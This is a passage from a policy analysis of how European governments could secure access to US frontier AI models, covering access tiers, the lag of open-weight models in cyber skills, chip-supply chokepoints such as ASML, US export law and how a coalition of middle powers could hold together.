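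In every tier, Anthropic keeps data to monitor for misuse unless the customer has an exemption, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, and work for customers needs a separate application. This is awkward for a national cyber agency, whose job is to protect other people's systems. It is unclear whether a hospital the agency helps would count as a customer, so a government should settle this in writing.

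The choice of partners can also cause trouble. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Tom Reed mentions a Wired report that the June order was partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the US administration accused of ties to China. Leicht thinks checks on such ties are inevitable. A government that wants its companies in these programmes should check for them before Washington does.

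**Parity with US government users** would give an allied government the same early access to new models that American agencies can get, up to 30 days before other partners. A lab can't offer this alone, because it affects US national security. Leicht thinks offering data-centre capacity would help only a little, and that the main task is agreeing security standards. The UK's AISI comes closest to parity, since it tests many models before release, but it depends on arrangements with the labs and didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. An exemption signed by the Commerce Department in advance would probably have worked in June, because a lab can identify a government's account far more easily than a consumer's nationality. This is untested, since no ally has had such an exemption.

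**Weights in secure European data centres** give the most protection and are the hardest to get. Leicht warns that weights in a poorly secured data centre would be a serious vulnerability, and that many countries haven't started to secure their data centres. The US government would also have a stronger legal basis for demanding a licence than it had in June, because the model itself would leave the United States.

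Hosting a model in Europe would not be enough to secure access to it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the June order as covering exports, re-exports and transfers inside a foreign country. An American cloud company running the model in Frankfurt would probably have had to switch it off. If a European state held the copy and ran it with its own staff, nobody could have stopped it remotely, though continuing to run it might have broken US law. The lab would also have had to stop sending updates, so the copy would gradually have become outdated.

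### How much the best model matters

The case for insisting on frontier access is strongest in cyber defence, where a defender has to find every hole but an attacker needs only one. Barczentewicz argues in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that AI will favour defenders only if their tools are much better than the attackers'. Mythos Preview found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and by early June the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits.

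The economic case is more speculative because it rests on a forecast. Beyond his argument about competing firms, Leicht fears in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the effects of a permanent two-month lag would compound, as companies with the best models improve their products and research faster. He makes this conditional on AI progress continuing, perhaps even accelerating.

AI Frontiers, however, argued a week into the cutoff that most work in the European economy didn't need Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had comparable capabilities, was still on sale, and the short-term economic cost was likely to be modest. Barczentewicz runs a legal research system on small open-weight models and keeps the frontier models for coding and for checking the small models' work. But getting good results from a weaker model takes expert time, which can cost more than using the better model. In security,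 organisations often need to fix basic problems before they need a better model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

Open-weight models are a useful test of "good enough", because Europe could run them without anyone's permission. In May 2026, Epoch AI put them four months behind the closed frontier on general ability, up from about three months in October 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) implies a longer lag. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June and probably the best open-weight model at the time, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

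UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched dated from November 2025 and February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 sharply raised the frontier in April. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

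The next strong Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, fell well short of the best models when the British and American institutes jointly tested it in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The most serious result on this test is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the best models achieved it for an average of 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5.

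These figures probably exaggerate the difference an ordinary customer would notice, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network. So an open-weight model can already break into a small, badly protected organisation if someone gives it a way in.

In the latest comparison, from October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months on cyber skills. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the lag has grown since July, but it gives no sign that open models have caught up after the April jump. There was already a dispute in the spring over whether the gap was widening. CAISI found that it was, according to *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). CAISI's measure covered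 five fields, while AISI's finding that the gap was narrowing covered only cyber skills.

Being six months behind is tolerable for most office work but dangerous for anyone searching for unknown software flaws. The delay would also matter more if AI progress sped up, because models would improve more in those six months. For many organisations, though, the urgent problem is slow patching, and a hospital, for example, can install updates sooner without a frontier model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, for about $1,000 each.

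### Sorting four institutions

A government can apply this by asking how long each institution can wait for a new model and how long it can manage if the current one becomes unavailable. The answers below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Institution | What to ask for | Longest wait for a new model | Longest interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Commercial parity from at least two suppliers | About six months | A day |
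| Hospital network | Commercial parity, security products and a local backup | About six months | Minutes for clinical uses |
| Bank | Commercial parity and vetted access for its security team | No longer than its rivals | Hours |
| National cyber agency | Restricted programmes now, then government parity and some held weights | A few weeks | Hours |

A ministry mostly drafts, translates and processes cases, and a six-month-old model can do that. Its main risk is being overcharged. Units that face well-equipped opponents, such as those handling tax litigation or merger control, are exceptions and should get new models at the same time as the other side's law firms.

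A **hospital network** needs continuity, which means a tested local model that can take over the essential tasks. Parity alone wouldn't protect patients, because it would still hold if American hospitals lost the model too. For security, the hospital needs repaired software more than direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that use Mythos in the background and return only a list of flaws or suggested patches. The hospital's software suppliers could run those scans. Patient records should stay out of Mythos models, which keep data for 30 days by default.

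Parity suits a **bank** well because no bank gains an advantage over its competitors if they all lose the model at once. There was no parity in April, when JPMorganChase was a Glasswing launch partner while European finance ministers and the European Central Bank were still demanding access. Heise reports that BNP Paribas expanded its work with Mistral in the meantime. A bank's security staff can now apply for Defense Access, and the few people who test interbank transfer systems have a case for Specialized Access.

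The **national cyber agency** has the least time. If open-weight models take six or seven months to reach today's frontier, defenders have roughly that long before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. ENISA's five-month wait for Mythos used up most of that period. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, which is a good argument for using several suppliers. Being even one version behind can matter, since Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of cyber scenarios and Mythos 5.1 only 61.7%.

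Europe can shorten the next wait for access by preparing now. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre plan to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. National agencies could complete their background checks and set up managed devices before they apply.

The most demanding requests therefore cover few people, perhaps a few dozen in each country under Anthropic's current limits, while commercial parity would cover whole economies. A government can negotiate the two separately, asking the labs for parity and Washington for an exemption for a short list of agencies. Leicht thinks such narrow exemptions are not especially hard to get. The EU's unsuccessful request in June was much broader and covered American chips and models in general.

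## What middle powers control in the AI supply chain

When the EU made its request in June, it had little to offer in return beyond its signature on Pax Silica. An alliance of middle powers could offer or threaten more, because its members sell the United States things it can't yet make itself. guywj cites an inventory of these countries' assets by Judith Dada, who co-wrote *Europe 2031*. Only three of the assets listed are chokepoints: Dutch lithography, South Korean memory and Japanese chipmaking equipment. The others are Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data, and British talent and security expertise.

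| Asset | Main suppliers | Share of world supply | Time to replace | If withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | A decade or more | Growth in advanced chips slows after a year or so |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss, Germany | 100% | About a decade | ASML can't finish new machines |
| Chipmaking equipment and materials | Tokyo Electron, Nikon, Canon and chemical companies, Japan | Varies; about 90% of photoresist | One to several years | Chip factories slow down as stocks run out |
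| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | About 80% in 2025 | Two to four years | Fewer AI chips within months |
| Energy and sites | Norway, Canada | Small | One to two years, by building elsewhere | AI labs go to other countries |
| Industrial data | German and Japanese manufacturers | No good measure | Several years | Slower progress in factory AI |
| Testing expertise | UK AISI | No good measure | A year or two | Labs lose an outside check |

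The Japanese and South Korean shares are rounded industry estimates, and the replacement times are rough judgements.

### Machines, materials and memory

Germany and the United States could each stop the production of new EUV machines almost as effectively as the Netherlands, because each has a company that is the only supplier of an essential part. The machines print circuits with light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so mirrors have to steer it through a vacuum. According to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, only the German company Zeiss makes these mirrors. The light comes from droplets of tin heated by a laser, and only Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, can build the light source, working with the German laser-maker Trumpf.

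ASML began investing in EUV around 1996, but chipmakers only started mass production with it in about 2019. A competitor today would know that the method works, but would have to recreate the suppliers and skills. Canon is developing a way to stamp circuits onto silicon instead, but hasn't found stamps that last. Older ASML machines, which use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, are a partial substitute. According to The Economist, Chinese companies use them in repeated steps to make chips near the cutting edge, with higher costs and more errors. But anyone cut off by ASML would struggle to do the same, because Nikon is the only other maker of suitable DUV machines.

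Japan's strength is spread over many products. Tokyo Electron makes the equipment that coats silicon wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive layer that takes the printed pattern, and Japanese chemical companies make most of the photoresist. Photoresist doesn't keep for long, so a chip factory, or fab, would run short within months if Japan stopped exporting it. Japan could therefore do damage sooner than the Netherlands could by withholding new EUV machines, but a determined buyer could replace the chemical faster than the machines.

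Losing South Korea's memory would also disrupt the supply of leading AI chips quickly, because they can't work without it. But the American company Micron makes most of the memory that South Korea doesn't, so Washington could turn to expanding a domestic supplier.

### Energy, data and expertise

Norway and Canada have cheap hydropower and room for data centres. If a country refuses a site, the lab will just build in another country, so energy is useful as something to offer rather than withhold. The value of that offer depends on how fast the host can build.

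The bargaining value of industrial data is harder to judge. Brookings argues that competitors can't easily replicate the records that factory machines produce. Companies can also train a shared model on these records without the raw data leaving the plant. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, is building models for robots and factories on similar reasoning, but its planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The data gives Japan something to trade, but Japan still depends on US chips.

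A buyer can also get the data by acquiring the company that holds it. In *Europe 2031*, a fictional American lab called Atlas buys European manufacturers for this reason. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, a sale that Chatham House, the London think tank, considers a major strategic loss for the UK. Chatham House recommends that governments give themselves the power to block such acquisitions. For industrial data and AI talent, that power matters more than export controls.

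British testing expertise is valuable to labs, but they can manage without it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

### Taiwan's separate position

Taiwan controls a chokepoint as strong as ASML's. According to Fortune (2024), TSMC made 92% of the world's advanced chips. If production in Taiwan stopped, the supply of new AI chips would collapse within months, long before TSMC's American factories could take over.

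Neither Dada's list nor the coalition in *Europe 2031* includes Taiwan, which depends on American support against China and could hardly threaten the United States with a chip embargo. Most European governments also don't formally recognise Taiwan as a state, which makes a treaty awkward, but they could still work with TSMC as a company.

Taiwan also complicates any Dutch threat to embargo ASML's exports. IEP@BU's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* describes ASML and TSMC as two closely connected chokepoints. TSMC is ASML's largest customer, so an embargo aimed at the US would hit Taiwan first.

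### Four questions about leverage

Being hard to replace is not enough. Dylan sets three conditions for a middle power that wants to use a chokepoint. The stronger country must have no easy substitute, it must lose more from a cutoff than the middle power does, and the middle power must be able to survive retaliation for long enough. A negotiator can test each asset with four more specific questions:

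1. Can the buyer replace it?
2. How soon does withholding it hurt?
3. Who is hurt first?
4. Can Washington block the move?

South Korean memory does well on the second question but poorly on the others, because Micron could replace part of the supply, the first losses would fall on SK Hynix and Samsung, and South Korea relies on American troops. ASML does best on the first question, which is why so much of the debate is about ASML. The answer to the fourth depends on American export law.

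### How US law reaches a Dutch machine

US export controls can apply to a product made abroad in two main ways. The first is the *de minimis* threshold, under which the controls apply if controlled American parts or technology make up more than a set share of the product. The second is the foreign direct product rule. As the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) explains, this rule covers products that come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a plant or major equipment that does. A machine with no American parts can therefore still fall under US law because of the tools used to make it.

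ASML would have trouble escaping either test. It gets its light source from San Diego, has a large research site in Connecticut and develops inspection tools in California. Its machines contain chips designed with American software. Dylan says ASML makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The changes were lenient toward allies. TIMEWELL notes that the equipment provisions exempt shipments from Japan, and Dylan describes them as covering ASML machines re-exported from third countries.

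Congress is considering a much tougher version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It would give allies 150 days, which the government could extend once by up to 90 days, to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China and servicing it there. If an ally still refused, the Commerce Department would have to control that country's equipment itself. The bill's content threshold is zero, so a single American component would bring equipment under the controls. The bill also covers products that contain chips presumably made with American technology, which would include almost any modern machine.

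The Dutch government strongly objects to such measures, which a foreign ministry spokesperson called "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). The bill is now tied to the annual US defence bill, but Democratic senator Ruben Gallego says it may slip to 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*).

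All these rules let Washington forbid a sale, but none lets it force a Dutch company to deliver a machine to Arizona. Washington can still cut off ASML's supply of American parts and stop it from making up for lost sales by selling more to China.

### Applying the test to ASML

The answers differ between new machines and the servicing of machines that customers already have.

| Question | New EUV machines | Servicing installed machines |
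|---|---|---|
| Can the US replace it? | Not for a decade or so | Partly, with customers' technicians and ASML's American staff |
| How soon does it hurt? | After a year or more | Probably within weeks or months |
| Who is hurt first? | ASML and its suppliers, then TSMC and South Korean chipmakers | Fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, or in Arizona if the Dutch target only those |
| Can Washington block it? | It can't force delivery, but it can stop ASML's production | It can put pressure on American staff and restrict American parts |

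An embargo on **new machines** would take effect slowly. ASML makes around 70 EUV machines a year, so a six-month embargo would hold back about 35. Customers would keep producing chips at the same level with the machines they have. They would lose growth in production, but the loss would take a while to show because a new machine needs months of installation and testing, and each wafer then spends months in the fab.

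Stopping all deliveries would immediately cost ASML up to €2.7 billion a month. The company's 2025 revenue was more than €32 billion, with less than 1% from Europe (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). By September 2026, ASML said it had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe that year (Shilov, 2026, *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026*). The losses would spread through the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, which received most of the €16 billion ASML spent on suppliers in 2024.

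The Netherlands could try to spare friendly countries by withholding ASML's machines only from fabs in the United States. But TSMC could still make chips for American customers in Taiwan, so this would damage US plans for domestic production more than the US supply of AI chips. To hurt the American AI labs, the embargo would have to cover Taiwan and South Korea. ASML's chief executive has said that the United States buys 80% of advanced chips (Zafar, 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*). A broad embargo would eventually affect those buyers, but it would first hurt a country Europe wants in its alliance.

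Withholding **servicing** would take effect faster. ASML stations engineers at its customers' sites, and they learn some repairs only through experience, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle in the light source. Without their help and a supply of spare parts, machines would gradually break down. The speed is hard to predict because it depends on each customer's stock of parts and its own technicians' skills. Output could start falling within weeks at a badly prepared fab, while a well-stocked one might last many months.

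ASML's US operations would complicate a ban on servicing machines more than a ban on selling new ones. Some of the people and parts needed for repairs are in California and Connecticut, under US law, so the US government could press ASML's subsidiaries to keep American fabs running whatever the Dutch government decided. The damage from a service ban would also be very hard to undo, because every chipmaker would see its Dutch machines as a political risk and start to fund alternatives.

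ASML is therefore strong on the first question but weak on the third and fourth. A service ban does better on the second, but it is more provocative and Washington has more ways around it.

### What the Netherlands got in practice

The best evidence comes from 2022 to 2024, when the United States pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of advanced DUV machines to China. Dylan interviewed former senior officials from both governments to find out whether being home to ASML had helped the Dutch.

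Dutch control over ASML's exports seems to have helped the Netherlands at first. In October 2022 the US restricted exports by its own equipment makers, which US officials described as a way to show allies that it would share the costs. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 to limit exports, issued their controls in June, and let ASML keep shipping some machines under licence until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales doubled to 29% in 2023.

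The interviews suggest the opposite. According to Dylan, the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow China down. When US officials noticed the surge in shipments, the Dutch revoked export licences for the most advanced machines. In October 2023 the United States also claimed jurisdiction over some less advanced ASML machines by setting the threshold for US content at zero.

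Washington could have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One former official called it a "pistol on the table". Officials held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to work with its allies. Some also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American components. None of the former US officials mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

This is strong evidence against the idea that owning ASML automatically deters Washington. It is weaker evidence of what a real threat would do, because the Dutch never made one. The dispute was about sales to China, so the Netherlands risked losing revenue but not access to vital technology. A government facing an AI cutoff might accept far more risk. But the current US administration cares less about allies' goodwill, which was the main protection the Dutch had last time.

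### Interdependence as a weapon

Economic networks often depend on a few hubs, and whoever controls a hub can cut off the users downstream. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of pressure weaponised interdependence, and *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* (Dubach, 2026) gives a short account of it. In their theory, a state needs both legal authority over the hub and institutions capable of using that authority. The United States has both for frontier models, as the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed. Europe has a hub in ASML, but Casteels points out that export control is a national power, so the decision belongs to the Dutch government rather than the EU.

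Middle powers can also put pressure on the United States. Dubach argues that a US cutoff is less likely because it could provoke the Dutch into blocking the most advanced chip production, including in American factories. But this deterrent wouldn't reduce the damage if a cutoff happened anyway. Bond University goes further, arguing that the United States doesn't control the most important lever in the contest with China.

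That is true of the machines, but not of everything inside them. Either an American ban on Cymer's exports or a Dutch embargo would stop new EUV machines, so either government could ruin ASML, but keeping it running takes both. Export restrictions also push the targeted country to develop substitutes. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, says that limiting sales to China only makes Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. American officials had the same worry about American components.

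### The ultimatum in *Europe 2031*

The scenario by Juijn and colleagues ends with a contest over who can hold out longer. In March 2031 the US vice president proposes moving ASML into a Dutch-American holding company in which Washington would control output, customers and technology transfer. In return the United States would invest heavily and initially pay each European citizen perhaps €100 a year. When the Dutch, German and French leaders decline, the White House threatens to cut the whole EU off from American AI. China then threatens to review its exports of rare earths and robots if the Dutch sign, and the scenario ends before the Europeans decide.

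In the scenario, Washington "holds all the cards". It has gathered enough EUV machines and maintenance knowledge through its Taiwanese partners to do without ASML for longer than Europe can do without frontier AI.

For new machines this is plausible. The United States would see little effect for a year, but a European bank or hospital that relied on American models for essential work would be in trouble within hours. The threat in the scenario is also much broader than the June order, which covered only two models.

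The claim is weaker for servicing, because it assumes that the United States has already learned to maintain the machines without the Netherlands, which stockpiling them wouldn't achieve. There is also a tension in the plot, because Washington and Beijing are in a race where a year matters enormously, so even a modest slowdown in chip supply would hurt the side in the lead.

Europe could probably hold out longer in a dispute today than in the fictional 2031, since most of its companies don't yet depend on AI agents for their daily work. A tested backup for hospitals and ministries would also give Europe more time and make any threat involving ASML more believable.

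Casteels criticises the scenario for treating ASML as one of Europe's few remaining sources of leverage. He argues that the market, the technology and the legal power lie mainly in the United States, and that it would be harder for the Netherlands to replace American customers and components than for Washington to do without Dutch consent. In *ASML's warning for Europe*, Blackman (2026) argues that no region controls enough of the AI supply chain to direct it by allocating chips.

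These are fair objections to the claim that ASML guarantees access, but the scenario doesn't really make that claim. In its 2028 chapter, the Dutch give in after Washington threatens to use the foreign direct product rule. In 2029, EU governments vote down a plan to restrict ASML's exports to fabs in Arizona and its servicing of them. Critics share the scenario's view that ASML alone can't protect Europe, but disagree with it about whether a group of countries could do better, which depends on whether the group stays united.

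### Threats, promises and a possible trade

Brookings argues that middle powers shouldn't use their supply positions to apply pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It expects Washington to respond even to a careful coalition, for example with licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts, or pressure through security ties. Leicht also prefers cooperation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argues that AI labs have promised new medicines and robots, and will need partners to test the medicines and build the factories. Chatham House recommends formal deals in which a country exchanges a specialised capability for long-term access to advanced models.

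ASML wants to sell its machines, so the United States already has a reliable supply and no reason to offer anything in return for a promise of one. Europe would have to promise something extra, such as more machines, faster repairs or priority for certain fabs. This could be worth a lot if demand for compute keeps growing, because Dylan expects ASML to become a key bottleneck. European governments and American funders could both pay to expand Zeiss's mirror production and train engineers.

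A government can't promise Washington priority deliveries that the manufacturer hasn't agreed to. In 2023 the Dutch government was surprised by how many machines ASML was sending to China, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive. Any public money for a manufacturer should therefore come with a contract that settles which deliveries get priority.

The MATCH Act gives the Netherlands something to trade sooner. Washington wants Dutch controls on China, and the bill's sponsors write that a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" is the best way to get them. The Hague could ask for one of those incentives to be an exemption from future AI cutoffs. Agreeing to the controls would be a large sacrifice, because ASML would lose Chinese sales and Beijing might retaliate. Washington could also impose the controls without Dutch consent, which limits what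 it would offer. But Dutch cooperation would still help the United States, since the Dutch government knows ASML's business better and can enforce the rules at home. In the scenario, the Dutch give in on the same issue and get nothing in return.

Europe handed over everything at the start with Pax Silica, and it should also avoid doing that again. It could release money for new production in stages and stop if Washington broke its promise on access. Withholding the money would hurt the United States less than an embargo, but the Dutch could sustain it because ASML would still be selling machines.

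## Forming an alliance and keeping it together

If ASML stopped its deliveries, the Netherlands would bear most of the losses, while all the allies would share the benefit. No Dutch government is likely to accept that alone. The members can use their separate assets to bargain as a group only if they agree in advance on what they want from Washington, how they will respond to a refusal, and who will compensate the country that loses most.

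An agreement also lets countries make up for the limits of each other's assets. If the Netherlands withheld its older lithography machines, Nikon could take some of the orders unless Japan had promised to turn them down. Withholding Japanese photoresist as well would put pressure on chipmakers sooner, because they would miss it long before they missed new Dutch machines. A group could also offer Washington more than one country could alone, such as faster machine deliveries combined with powered sites in Norway, and ask for a single list of exempt users in return.

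### Three designs

| Design | What it brings | How it decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU-27 | Trade policy and a market of 450 million people | Usually by qualified majority, often after a search for consensus | Slow, and without Japan, South Korea, the UK, Norway or Canada |
| Eight asset holders | Lithography, memory, materials, energy and expertise | Agreement among eight governments | No institutions, and each departure removes an asset |
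| Bilateral deals with common minimum terms | Each country's own relationship with Washington | Each government signs for itself | Washington can reward whoever signs first |

Juijn and colleagues propose the group of eight, perhaps with help from the European Commission. Their narrator, Caroline, blames the loss of ASML on the attempt to coordinate 27 countries. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, would instead start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that the UK, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, but would leave them an open invitation. However, he is writing about a jointly built frontier model, which would cost its members far more than a bargaining pact, so those three countries might join a pact even if they refused to help build a model.

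Bilateral deals would suit governments that don't want to be seen uniting against the United States. Each would negotiate alone but reject any deal that lacked agreed minimum terms, such as advance notice of restrictions, an exemption for named agencies and fair treatment in a shortage. The most useful term would be a most-favoured-nation clause, which gives every signatory any better terms that another one gets later. Washington would have to agree to the clause, however, and it has an obvious reason to refuse, because it could no longer win over one country with better terms without offering them to the rest.

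### Who holds the powers in Europe

A 2021 EU regulation sets a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but national authorities make most of the licensing decisions for their own exporters. A government can also control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and other member states can then require licences for the same goods. A few EU countries can therefore coordinate their export controls without waiting for all 27 to agree.

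A general EU authorisation covers most dual-use exports to the United States but not those to Taiwan or South Korea. This complicates any plan to use ASML as leverage, because the Dutch government has more freedom to restrict machines going to friendly fabs in Taiwan and South Korea than those going to Arizona. A ban on exports to Arizona would probably need a change at EU level or a separate legal basis.

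The EU sets tariffs and makes trade agreements for its member states. The Commission negotiates, and the Council, where the national governments sit, usually decides by qualified majority. Germany therefore can't promise Japan a joint tariff response, but it can promise money and coordinated export licences.

The EU's strongest legal tool against economic pressure is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision. The procedure has four steps:

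1. The Commission examines the case, normally within four months.
2. The Council decides whether this is coercion. It has eight weeks, or ten at most, and needs a qualified majority of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population.
3. The Commission tries to settle the dispute through negotiation, mediation or adjudication.
4. If that fails, the Commission can adopt countermeasures, which a committee of member states reviews. These can include tariffs, limits on exports and services, and exclusion from public contracts.

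No single country has a veto at any stage, which makes the instrument more usable than its reputation suggests. It still would have been useless in June 2026, because Washington made no demand of Europe, so the order was hardly coercion in the legal sense, and the order ended long before an examination could have finished. The instrument is better suited to a slower dispute, such as one in which Washington made access to models depend on the EU dropping a fine against an American company. It also allows the Commission to coordinate with other countries under similar pressure, so Japan or the UK could act alongside the EU without joining anything.

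### Why a member would leave

Leicht expects Washington to try to split members off one at a time. He gives the example of Washington offering the UK huge data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. The US commonly grants such exemptions, as it did for Japan in the 2024 equipment rules.

An example with invented numbers shows why the offer works. Suppose a member values a lasting guarantee of access at 10 points and ordinary access without a guarantee at zero. If everyone stays, the coalition has a 60% chance of winning the guarantee, but each member loses 2 points to American pressure. Staying is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 points.

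Washington now offers this member a private exemption worth as much as the guarantee. Accepting it would end the pressure on the member, which thinks there is a 60% chance that Washington will keep its word. Leaving is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the member leaves.

The coalition's chance of success then falls to 30%, and staying is worth only 1 point to each remaining member, so the next one needs a much smaller bribe to leave. Once the coalition has fallen apart, Washington also has less reason to honour the exemptions it gave, so the first member to leave may have overestimated what its exemption was worth.

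In general, a member stays if

*p* × *G* − *C* > *q* × *E* − *D*

Here *p* is the coalition's chance of success, *G* is the value of the guarantee and *C* is the harm from American pressure. On the other side, *q* is the chance that the private exemption lasts, *E* is its value and *D* is what the member loses by leaving. The members can change most of these numbers by making commitments to each other.

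**Pooled money** raises *D*. Each member pays into a fund that compensates whichever country bears the cost of a dispute, and a member that leaves loses its share. Suppose the share is worth 3 points.

**Joint licensing** lowers *E*. If exports of the key goods need the group's approval, a departing member can't hand its asset to Washington immediately, so Washington offers less. The coalition also keeps more of its strength after a departure. Suppose the exemption is now worth 5 points instead of 10, and the coalition's chance of success after a departure is 50% instead of 30%.

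An agreed response to a cutoff raises the chance of success (*p*) and lowers the cost of pressure (*C*), because Washington has to expect every member to react and can't concentrate its pressure on one country. Suppose it adds 20 percentage points to *p* and halves *C*.

| Commitment | Leaving | Staying if the others stay | Staying after one has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Pooled money | 3 | 4 | 1 |
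| Joint licensing | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Agreed response | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| All three | 0 | 7 | 6 |

With these numbers, any one commitment is enough to keep the member in while it trusts the others to stay. No single commitment reliably keeps it in once another member has left, and pooled money alone would do so only if more than 5 points were at stake. Any two commitments together would keep the member in even after the first departure. The exact values are arbitrary, but other reasonable numbers would probably show the same pattern, in which a coalition that relies on one commitment is stable only while its members trust each other to stay.

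### Making the commitments hold

Leicht's solution is for members to commit most of their resources at the start, including money, talent and access to infrastructure, in a way that a defector can't claw back. In a bargaining coalition, this depends heavily on where the resources are held. A jointly funded data centre in the defector's own country would offer little protection, since the defector would still have the building. Money held elsewhere is better, but Washington could offer to reimburse the loss, so committing it early makes defection less attractive without ruling it out.

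Joint licensing is harder to enforce because a parliament can repeal it. It still delays a member's departure and makes it public, which is useful when two governments could otherwise settle the matter privately. The members would have to write the rule before a crisis, because no government will hand over control of a national champion during one.

The agreed response needs a trigger and a first step mild enough for every member to take. If any member lost access to a frontier model, all of them might demand consultations within two days and, after a fixed deadline, suspend new subsidies for production that American customers want. A fully automatic embargo would be dangerous. The June order, which caused an 18-day outage, was probably not aimed at Europe, and halting exports of chip equipment in response would have started a trade war.

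### Members that depend on American troops

The example does not hold for countries whose security depends on the United States. Suppose the member above feared losing American protection almost twice as much as it valued the guarantee, so that pressure reduced its payoff by 18 points instead of 2. Even with all three commitments, which would halve that loss, staying would be worth −1 and leaving 0, so the member would leave.

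Japan and South Korea both host tens of thousands of American troops, and neither has another ally that could replace those troops against China or North Korea. Leicht cites the need for American security guarantees as a reason to doubt that either country, or the UK, would join the alliance. He also expects Washington to use defence and trade as leverage in a dispute about AI.

Eastern Europe has the same problem with Russia. In the scenario by Juijn and colleagues, Poland and the Baltic states move closer to Washington by late 2030, and in the final negotiation the Polish prime minister and the German chancellor push for the American offer. The Spanish leader prefers China, and the French president refuses both. The scenario is fictional, but it is hard to see why the real governments would choose differently.

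Poland, Romania and the Baltic states could not block use of the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, even with Germany's support. Blocking a decision requires countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. These five have about 14%, or about 32% with Germany. Outvoting them would be legal but unwise, since they could then make their own arrangements with Washington.

Asking less of exposed countries makes more sense. South Korea could promise not to fill orders that a partner had refused, and Poland could pay into the fund without taking part in countermeasures. Both could insist on the same minimum terms in their own deals. If Washington threatened their military protection, they would still have a reason to leave, but Washington would have less cause to make that threat.

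### Pax Silica

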